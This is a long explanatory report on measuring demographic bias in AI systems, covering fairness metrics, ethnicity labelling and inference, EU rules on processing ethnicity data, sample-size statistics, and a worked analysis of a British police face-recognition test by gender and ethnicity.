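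Error rates also have a practical advantage, because testers can estimate them even from data that contain too many people with the outcome being predicted. With such data, testers have to correct precision for the base rate in real use. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

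### How large a gap to tolerate

The best-known numerical limit is the four-fifths rule in American employment practice. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that selects 50% of male applicants meets the rule if it selects at least 40% of female applicants. The guidelines allow exceptions both above and below the threshold, for instance when the numbers are very small. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines. Employers can still use the ratio, but it compares selection rates rather than error rates.

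The ratio between two groups' rates depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. If a tool accepts 90% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, the acceptance ratio is 0.83, which would satisfy a four-fifths limit. But the tool rejects 10% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, so it rejects qualified women 2.5 times as often. An error ratio also can't be calculated when the group used as the baseline has no errors. Microsoft's product in Gender Shades made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so its error rate for darker-skinned women can't be expressed as a multiple of its rate for those men.

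A limit on the difference avoids these problems but is too lenient when errors are rare, as with face recognition in crowds. The same change can also improve the difference and worsen the ratio. If a higher threshold lowers two groups' false positive rates from 4% and 1% to 0.5% and 0.05%, the difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.45, while the ratio grows from 4 to 10. The COMPAS ratio also grew when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high-risk, with Black defendants going from about twice to three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

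It is safer to judge a gap by its confidence interval, the range of gaps that fit the data, than by its statistical significance. Some testers accept any gap that is not significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it, but in a small test even a large gap may not be significant. If a system wrongly flags 10 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the gap of 8 points is not significant at the usual 5% level. In a test with 100,000 of each, a gap between 10.0% and 10.4% would be. The confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points in the small test and from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the large one. With a limit of 5 points, only the large test shows that the system passes. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the limit therefore gives testers a reason to recruit enough people from the smallest group.

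The limit should be based on the expected harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants get a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the added penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a COMPAS flag added 30 days in jail, the 21-point difference would mean an extra 6.4 days on average for Black defendants who do not reoffend. The limit should also account for repeated exposure. If each passage carries an independent risk, a commuter who passes a police camera 500 times a year has about a 5% chance of at least one false match that year at a false match rate of 0.01%, and a 39% chance at a rate of 0.1%.

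When both kinds of error harm the person being assessed, the tester has to weigh one against the other. Suppose a cancer screening tool is used on two groups of 10,000 people, and 1% of each group has cancer. In the first group, the tool misses 10 cancers and sends 792 healthy people for needless follow-up. In the second, it misses 20 and sends 396. The second group is better off if a missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless follow-ups, but suffers about a third more harm than the first if it is as bad as 100. Patients and doctors are better placed than a software company to choose that weight, and whoever chooses it should do so before seeing which group it favours.

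ISO/IEC 19795-10 does not set an acceptable gap, but it allows regulators and buyers to set one. A police force could, for example, write into its contract a maximum false positive rate for every group and a maximum gap between groups. The maximum rate matters because a supplier can meet a gap limit by making the system worse for the better-served group.

### When face recognition measures disagree

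Biometric testers call a false positive a false match and a false negative a false non-match. After large tests by the US standards agency NIST found differences in both rates between demographic groups, researchers began to summarise each system's results in one fairness score. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that NIST's Patrick Grother introduced the Inequity Rate, which combines the largest ratio between groups' false match rates with the largest ratio between their false non-match rates.

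A score that weighs false matches and false non-matches equally can hide the error that matters for a particular use. Suppose one system has false match rates of 0.01% and 0.05% in two groups and a false non-match rate of 2% in both. Another has a false match rate of 0.01% in both groups and false non-match rates of 1% and 5%. The score would rate the systems the same, because each has a ratio of 5 between the groups for one error and 1 for the other. On a police watchlist, the first system would send officers to innocent people in one group five times as often as in the other. At a passport gate, the second would mainly cause more people from one group to queue for a manual check.

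For more than two groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10 lets the tester divide the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, or compute the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every group has the same rate, but it ignores how high the rates are, so error rates of 0.001% and 0.003% give the same value as 10% and 30%. The standard requires no single score, and ISO/IEC lists it as due for revision.

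The threshold matters as much as the formula. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that the standard recommends one threshold for all groups, whereas some earlier studies gave each group the threshold that maximised accuracy for that group. Separate thresholds make a system look fairer than it is. Unless the deployer will also use them, the test does not measure the system as it will be deployed.

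In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime summarises its comparison of 19 fairness measures. It found that different measures could lead to different conclusions, and that the right measure depended on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, says the work shows why no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

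Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. As the threshold rose, the gap in one model's accuracy fell from about 17 points to 7, while the gap in false negative rates stayed low. But Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, so the study measured no real difference by gender or ethnicity. It also reports an index of disagreement between 0.99 and 1.14, where 0 would mean perfect agreement. In its one table of group results, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index formula still gives about 0.9 for that table, apparently because it does not account for high accuracy being good and a high error rate being bad. The table also lists a group with error rates of 5% and 3% but an accuracy of 90%, which is impossible.

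The main arguments against relying on one score are therefore the arithmetic and Fime's comparison. A buyer can avoid most of the problem by asking for both error rates for every group at the threshold in use, since anyone can compute a ratio, a difference or a Gini coefficient from them.

### Which groups to compare

Testing by gender and ethnicity separately can miss a gap between groups that combine the two. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20 of 100 Black women and 20 of 100 white men, but none of 100 Black men or 100 white women. The false positive rate is then 10% for women, for men, for Black people and for white people. Grazioso and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", a term from Kearns and colleagues, who compare it to drawing electoral boundaries to fix a result. ISO/IEC 19795-10 defines groups that combine gender and ethnicity, so a tester can name them in the test plan.

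Two genders, six ethnic groups and four age bands combine into 48 groups, many of which will have too few members for a reliable estimate. Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each group's gap by its size. This keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating, but it also makes severe harm to a small minority look minor. A gap of 30 points for 1% of the population counts as 0.3 points. For a legal check on discrimination, it is better to report the small group separately and state that the evidence is insufficient.

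A reasonable minimum is to test every gender, every ethnic group in the population the deployer will use the system on, and every combination of the two. The tester can add groups identified in earlier tests or complaints, such as darker-skinned women in face analysis. Broad categories such as "non-white" need care, because their error rate is an average that can hide a much higher rate for one ethnic group.

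Maghool and Ceravolo warn that the choice of groups can reverse a result, a problem known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a face recognition system runs at a well-lit station and a dark one. Its false positive rate is 1% for women and 2% for men at the well-lit station, and 10% for women and 12% for men at the dark one. If 900 of 1,000 women but only 100 of 1,000 men use the dark station, the overall rates are 9.1% for women and 3% for men. A provider could truthfully report that women do better at both stations, even though they receive three times as many false matches overall, so the plan should require the overall rates too. Grazioso and colleagues similarly note that comparing only people who share an apparently legitimate factor, such as credit history, can mask a disparity if that factor is a proxy for ethnicity.

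Choosing groups after seeing the results can hide real gaps or produce false ones. A tester who wants the system to pass can merge categories until the gap disappears. A tester who searches widely is likely to find gaps that are due to chance. If a system is equally accurate for all 48 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 91%, assuming the comparisons are independent. Searching is still worthwhile, since nobody can list every vulnerable group in advance. The tester should apply the pass mark to the groups in the plan, then look for others and check any new gap on fresh data before treating it as established.

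## Building the test set: group labels and sample size

To compute a false positive rate for Black women, a tester needs to know which people in the test set are Black women, and needs enough of them. Many organisations never ask for ethnicity, and those that do record it tend to have the least reliable records for small or mixed groups. Test sets also often include too few people from some groups. A test set of 10,000 people may contain only 50 from the group that the system treats worst.

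### Asking people, and relying on records

Asking people for their own ethnicity is usually best. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a 2022 review, recommends this over an observer's judgement. But people do not always give the same answer. The review cites an analysis of US census data in which 6.1% of respondents, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey from the 1990s, 12% of American adolescents gave one answer at home and another at school. Answers change most among people from minorities and people of mixed background.

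The setting in which people are asked also matters. Police in England and Wales usually ask the people they stop and search for their ethnicity. In the year to March 2019, 40% of searches of Black people were recorded as "Other Black", which the British government's website Ethnicity facts and figures treats as a sign that the circumstances of a stop affect accuracy. People may also decline to answer. *Mark Pont to Jon Simmons*, a letter from Britain's statistics regulator, notes that self-defined ethnicity was missing for 20% of searches and that government statisticians filled the gap with the officer's impression. A tester who used such data would be mixing self-reported labels with officers' impressions.

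Staff sometimes guess a person's ethnicity or copy an earlier guess, so the ethnicity on file may not be self-reported. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) linked four sets of English health records to the 2021 census, in which people generally state their own ethnicity. In every set, agreement was at least 96% for the White British category and 93% for Bangladeshi, but at most 75% for the Mixed categories, 19% for Other Black and 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller.

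American records have similar weaknesses. According to *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, the records correctly identified 93% of white serving and retired personnel but only 62% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, and listed no ethnicity for about 63% of family members. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* found that 26.8% of patients at a children's hospital in Kansas City had two or more ethnicities in a survey, but only 11.6% did in the hospital's records. Merging small categories into large ones would improve the agreement, but the tester could no longer measure error rates for the small groups separately.

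### Observers and skin tone

Observers often disagree with the people they classify. In a Latin American project cited in the 2022 review, only 61% of interviewers' classifications matched the respondents' own, and in a Brazilian survey 75% did. Agreement was higher for white respondents than for minorities. An observer's label can still be useful when the harm depends on how others see a person, for example if a hiring tool learned from the decisions of recruiters who had met the applicants.

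Skin tone may matter more directly than ethnicity for systems that use cameras. Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades used the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale of how skin reacts to sunlight. Its first version covered only white skin, and its present six types still distinguish lighter skin more finely than darker skin. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail. With either scale, two raters may choose different values for the same face, and a photograph's lighting and camera settings change the apparent tone. A tester can avoid the second problem by measuring volunteers' skin with an instrument.

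Neither scale measures ethnicity, which is what discrimination law protects. Testing by skin tone can therefore help explain a gap between ethnic groups, but it cannot replace comparing those groups directly.

### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

When nobody has recorded ethnicity, American testers usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines how common a surname is in each group with the make-up of the person's neighbourhood:

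P(group, given name and area) ∝ P(name, given group) × P(group, given area)

If 0.2% of Black people and 0.1% of white people have a certain surname, a person with that name has a 67% probability of being Black in an area that is half Black and half white, but an 18% probability in an area that is 10% Black and 90% white. A tester who gives everyone the most likely label will therefore count the same person as Black at one address and white at the other.

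BISG's overall accuracy looks respectable. *STRATA* (2025) gives its error rate on Florida voters as 15.1%, but cites evidence that it often labels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports that BISG also works less well for younger people, possibly because it relies on old census data.

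Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. Of the people whom the method labelled Black, 74% had called themselves Black. Of the voters who had called themselves Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and labelled 32% as white. A tester should therefore ask a supplier of inferred labels what share of the people given each label belong to that group, and what share of the group's members receive the label.

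### How wrong labels change the gap

Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have true false positive rates of 2% and 10%, and 10% of the people in each have the other group's label. The measured rates are

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%
0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4, and the ratio from 5 to 3.3. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give the general rule for two groups within one area. If the labelling errors have no separate connection with the outcome, then

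measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where a and b are the shares of people under each label who belong to the other group. Here both are 10%, so the measured gap is 80% of the true one.

The gap shrinks more when one group is small. If the group with the 10% rate has 1,000 people and the other has 9,000, the same swaps put 900 people from the majority under the minority's label, alongside 900 who are correctly labeled. The measured rates become 6.0% and 2.1%, and the gap falls by half, to 3.9 points, so label errors alone could let a system pass a 5-point limit.

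Labelling errors that depend on the outcome can exaggerate a gap or create one. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 50 false positives, so there is no gap, and an observer labels the faces from photographs. Poor lighting makes some faces in the first group look darker and also causes the system to fail on them, so the observer puts 20 of that group's false positives in the second group. The observer also puts 20 people from the second group, none of them false positives, in the first. The measured false positive rates are now 3% and 7%, although only 2% of the labels are wrong.

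Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions in the same data. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for that person's postal area, age and gender, and compared each minority's average with that of white voters. These are the differences in dollars a month:

| Group | With self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | With inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
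| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

Inferred labels made the Asian and Hispanic gaps look smaller but the Black gap look 29% larger, probably because both the labelling method and insurers use addresses. The method tended to label Black people in mostly white areas, where premiums were lower, as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. Adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the exaggeration. Inferred labels could distort error rates in the same way for a fraud model that wrongly flags more people in poor neighbourhoods.

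This also happens with recorded labels in hospital data. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that wrong labels in Florida led to overestimates of severe childbirth complications among American Indian and Alaska Native women across the state. Within individual hospitals, wrong labels appeared to cause underestimates for white, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander women. A tester therefore cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the one measured with poor labels.

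Using each person's group probabilities is better than assigning each person a single label. A person with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the Black group's error rate, and the remaining 0.3 is split among the other groups. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter the most likely race, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities underestimated it by 1.4 points.

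But averaging does not remove errors that depend on the outcome. Chasalow and colleagues recommend combining the probabilities with a correction method called BIRDiE, which assumes that names make no difference to the outcome among people of the same ethnicity in the same area. This assumption is plausible for software that analyses X-rays but doubtful for a hiring tool that processes CVs with names on them, since the name itself may affect the tool's output.

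Name inference has also been hard to use in Europe because few countries publish tables of names by ethnicity. Chasalow and colleagues instead use lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone are misleading. For example, their list of Asian surnames included "Lee", but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore compares where similar names are common with where each group lives. It performed about as well as BISG on American voters, and also worked for religious sects in Lebanon, where the tables BISG needs do not exist. A European tester should still ask a random sample of people for their ethnicity and check the inferred labels against their answers, separately for people the AI system was right about and people it was wrong about.

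### Article 4a: permission to use ethnicity data

EU data protection law prohibits processing special category data, which include ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Gender is not in this category, so a tester can usually record it under the ordinary rules. Inferring ethnicity from names probably does not avoid the prohibition, because the result is still information about ethnic origin. Explicit consent is one exception, and it suits a panel of paid volunteers but is less suitable for job applicants, who may feel unable to refuse.

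Article 4a of the AI Act provides another exception. A provider of a high-risk system may process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 covers, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
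- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

Before July 2026 this permission was in Article 10 and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, under the same conditions. For them the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union gave the example of software that scores applications for public permits, which can exclude people from a service without being high-risk. The permission already applies,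 so providers can test by ethnicity well before their other duties begin.

Data protection authorities accepted the extension in principle but wanted it narrower. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the Commission's draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The draft required the processing only to be "necessary". The two bodies asked for the old standard of strict necessity, which lawmakers restored. They also found it unclear whether the draft created a new duty to look for bias, and the final text states that the extension creates no such duty.

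To prevent abuse, the authorities also wanted to limit the permission for systems that are not high-risk to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. Lawmakers only partly adopted this limit, specifying the kinds of harm in the final text but setting no minimum severity. The authorities acknowledged, however, that undetected bias may harm everyone on whom the system is later used.

Two of the conditions could complicate testing. An employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity apparently cannot pass this information to the company that sells it hiring software. The company could instead give the employer the software's scores so that the employer can compute the error rates. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to repeat a test on the same people after an update. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and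 data protection law interact, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the guidelines will cover bias detection.

### What synthetic data can replace

Article 4a requires a company to consider synthetic data first. Synthetic data let a tester change one thing at a time. A tester can generate 1,000 CVs, give each one a man's name and then a woman's, and count how often the hiring tool changes its decision. This shows whether the tool reacts to the name, and nobody has to disclose their gender or ethnicity. A tester can also vary the lighting on a synthetic face while keeping the face the same. Synthetic records can also reveal programming faults, such as a form that rejects certain surnames.

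Synthetic test cases cannot establish the error rate in the real population. In the CV experiment, the two versions differ only in the name. Real women's CVs may contain more career breaks or part-time work, and a tool that penalises these would still pass the test. Whoever writes the generator also decides which synthetic applicants are "qualified", so the test measures agreement with that decision.

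A generator also does not create new information about a small group. If it was trained on photographs of 200 Somali women, 100,000 synthetic faces may repeat the features of those 200 and miss the variety among other Somali women. An error rate measured on the synthetic faces would have a tiny calculated margin of uncertainty, even though the evidence came from only 200 people. Synthetic data can therefore add to a sample of real people in a per-group test of a high-risk system, but cannot replace it.

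### How many people a test needs

The true error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. If a test finds no errors among 100 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 401 people, the size of the group in a British test of police face recognition, the limit would be 0.75%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 people and no errors.

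Comparing two groups takes more people. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant at the 5% level. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
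| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

One group's error rate is double the other's in every row, but detecting the difference takes far more people when errors are rare. Mistakes in the group labels increase the number further. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, error rates of 1% and 2% appear as 1.1% and 1.9%, and the tester needs about 3,600 people in each group instead of 2,300.

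Only people who could suffer the error count towards these numbers. To compare false negative rates in a cancer test, the tester needs 2,300 people with cancer from each group. If a combined group makes up 2% of the population and 10% of its members have cancer, a random sample would need 1.15 million people to include 2,300 members of that group with cancer.

Testers therefore have to recruit deliberately from small groups. This does not distort a group's own error rates as long as the recruits resemble the whole group, which twenty-year-old students from one university would not. Adding more people from the majority hardly helps. With 500 women and 50,000 men, a tester would detect a difference between error rates of 2% and 1% only about a third of the time.

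### Repeated images and other dependent data

The formulas assume that each observation is independent, but ten photographs of one person are not ten people. If the system fails on one of them, perhaps because of the shape of the person's face, it will probably fail on others. With n images in total and m images of each person, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results are for images of the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a test has 5,000 images of 500 people, ten of each. If ρ is 0.5, the images are worth about 909 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth 500.

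The correction can overturn a claim that a system passed its test. If the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.06% for 5,000 independent images but 0.6% for 500 independent people. A tester who has seen no errors cannot estimate ρ from the results, so it is safer to use the number of people as the sample size.

Face recognition also compares images in pairs, which makes the data look even larger. A tester can form 124,750 pairs of different people from 500 people, but each person appears in 499 of those pairs. One person whose face resembles many others can cause a large share of the false matches. The formula above does not account for this overlap. A tester can instead draw people from the test set at random, with repeats, recalculate the error rate, and do this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. The tester has to draw each person with all their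 images, rather than draw single pairs. Results for patients from the same hospital, or for claims handled by the same official, can be dependent in a similar way.

### Many comparisons, and proof of equality

The simplest way to limit false alarms when comparing many groups is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 48 comparisons, a gap has to be significant at about the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate then takes about 5,000 people per group. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. It is a better choice when the tester is searching for gaps in groups outside the test plan.

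Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. A provider that wants a clean result could add dozens of unimportant comparisons and then dismiss a serious gap as statistically insignificant. It is therefore best to name a few main comparisons in the test plan and correct only for those.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large, so a provider that wants to show that two groups have similar error rates needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the rates are equal, whereas an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerable limit, and the provider has to produce evidence that it is smaller. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the first group's rate could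 exceed the second's by the limit or more, and the other tests the reverse. The system passes if the provider can reject both possibilities, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus and plus the limit.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 of 500 men (2%) and 16 of 500 women (3.2%). The gap of 1.2 points is not statistically significant. But its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.9 points, which extends past a limit of 2 points, so the system fails the equivalence test. The provider would have to test more people.

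Even a fair system needs a large sample to pass. If both groups truly have a 2% error rate and the limit on the difference is 1 percentage point, the provider needs about 3,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. When a system must pass for every group, the tester can keep the risk of wrongly approving it at 5% without correcting for multiple comparisons, because one failure is enough to reject it. However, a fair system is then more likely to fail for at least one group by chance, so the provider needs even more people in each group.

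### Small groups and adaptive tests

Some groups are too small for any of these tests. One option is partial pooling, which combines a group's own error rate with the average rate across all groups and gives the group's own rate more weight the larger the group is. Suppose a system makes 4 errors on 40 people from a small group, a rate of 10%, while the average is 2%. If the average gets as much weight as 160 people, it contributes 2% of 160, or 3.2 errors, and the pooled estimate is (4 + 3.2)/200, or 3.6%.

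Pooled estimates are usually more accurate across many groups, because a rate from 40 people can be high or low by luck. But pooling assumes that the groups resemble each other, which is what the tester is trying to find out. If the system does fail 10% of this group, pooling hides most of the problem. Testers can use pooled estimates to decide which groups to study next, but should still report the 4 errors in 40 people and the interval around that rate, roughly 3% to 24%.

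Adaptive tests use early results to decide whom to test next. A simple version starts with a pilot and then recruits more people from the groups whose error rates are most uncertain. The gain in precision can be modest. For two groups with error rates of 1% and 10%, testing 2,000 people from each gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points for the measured gap. Testing 1,000 from the first group and 3,000 from the second reduces the margin to about 1.2 points. Checking results as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% to about 19% if a tester looks ten times and stops at the first significant gap. The plan therefore has to specify a test designed for repeated looks.

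More ambitious methods choose the individual cases. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents an algorithm, ALeBi, for an outside auditor who has a pool of cases and can query a model but not see inside it. ALeBi chooses comparisons between members of different groups and learns where the model treats them differently, without reconstructing the model. Ajarra and Basu prove an upper limit on the number of queries that is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the margin of error. Halving the margin therefore about doubles the limit, whereas ordinary random sampling would require four times as many cases. The limit also grows with the complexity of the kind of model under test, so it may be too high to be useful for a large neural network.

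Another version of the algorithm allows for a company that falsifies some answers when the auditor's running estimate begins to show a gap. It works if the company falsifies each answer with a probability below one half. This version is relevant to outside audits, where the company has a reason to look good.

ALeBi, however, measures gaps in selection rates, not error rates. Saving queries helps less with error rates, because the test is limited by the number of people whose group and correct answer are both known. For many systems, the correct answer is missing for part of the population.

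## Testing face recognition by gender and ethnicity

Face recognition is easier to test than most high-risk systems because a tester who photographs volunteers knows the right answer to every search. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, completed such a test of software that every police force in the country uses. The results show large gaps between demographic groups that the overall error rate doesn't show, and documents that journalists later obtained show what the police did about them.

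The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, and the software returns the most similar faces. The police call this retrospective face recognition because it works on existing pictures, not on people walking past a camera. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

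### People, photographs and searches

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for 401 people. The adults came from agencies for actors and film extras, and the under-18s came from the police cadets. All stated their own gender and ethnicity and agreed to the use of their photographs, which the Metropolitan Police had gathered in 2022 to test a different product.

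| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and other | 8 | 16 |

Their ages ranged from 12 to 76, so "women" and "men" below include teenagers. The laboratory published no separate error rates for the 24 people in the last row.

To test whether the software could find the volunteers among many strangers, the laboratory built a reference database from about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody images of about 116,000 people. It used about 30,000 images for each of the six combinations of gender and ethnicity in the first three rows. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the person in the search image, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, the laboratory had removed that photograph, so the software should have found nobody.

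### The two identification rates

Each kind of search has its own rate:

True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people who are in the database

False positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold / searches for people who are not in the database

The false negative rate is 100% minus the first of these. The second is a false positive rate that counts searches, so a search that returns one wrong person counts the same as one that returns fifty.

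Without a threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more, and it could not process the image in the remaining search. Accuracy was practically the same across groups. But without a threshold, the software always returns candidates, even when the person is not in the database. The laboratory set it to return the 200 best candidates, so in that case all 200 are wrong. With a threshold, the software can return an empty list.

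### Results by threshold

These are the false positive identification rates, in percent, at five thresholds:

| Person in the search image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
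| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

And these are the true positive identification rates, also in percent:

| Person in the search image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
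| White | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 91.3 |
| Asian | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Black | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 86.9 |
| Black women | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| Black men | 99.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 83.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software found 99% of the people it should have found overall and returned a wrong person in 2.7% of the other searches. Black women were 15% of the volunteers but, if everyone contributed about the same number of images, account for roughly 55% of those false positives. The overall rate is low because white people, the largest group in the test, had hardly any false positives.

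Splitting the results by one attribute at a time is not much better. The rate for white women was only 0.1%, but the rates of 3.8% for all women and 1.5% for all men suggest a moderate problem affecting women in general. The 5.5% for Black people is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test but created a gap in false negatives between ethnic groups. The software missed 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people (17% of Black men). It could still tell these people apart from everyone else, since it had ranked the correct match first for nearly all of them when there was no threshold, but correct matches scored below 0.90 more often for some groups than for others.

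The gap in false positives matters more for the police, since a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. On the laboratory's photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise because it nearly eliminates false positives and still finds 97% of the people it should find.

### How sure the laboratory could be

The main gaps at 0.80 are well established. Chance would produce gaps as large as those between white people and the other two groups, or between Black women and Black men, in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons. With twelve main comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level from 5% to about 0.4%, and these gaps would remain significant. The gap between women and men would not, because chance would produce one that large in 2.5% of tests.

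The exact sizes are much less certain. With 60 Black women in the test, the 95% confidence interval around their 9.9% false positive rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for white people has a standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could move an estimate) of 0.04 percentage points, as one would expect if every false positive in the group came from one person's photographs. It is therefore safer to say that the rate was around 10% for Black women and close to zero for white women than to give a ratio. Newspapers reported that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women (9.9% divided by 0.1%), but one more white woman with a false match could have halved that ratio.

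At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. The overall rate of 0.2% means only about eight false positives in 3,914 searches, and about seven of them involved Black women. Several may have come from the same woman, since each volunteer supplied around ten photographs. There were no false positives among the 168 white people. If each person counts as one observation, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8%, which is above the 1.2% for Black women, so the test cannot rule out equal rates. If the true rates were 0.1% and 1.2%, a tester would need roughly 830 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

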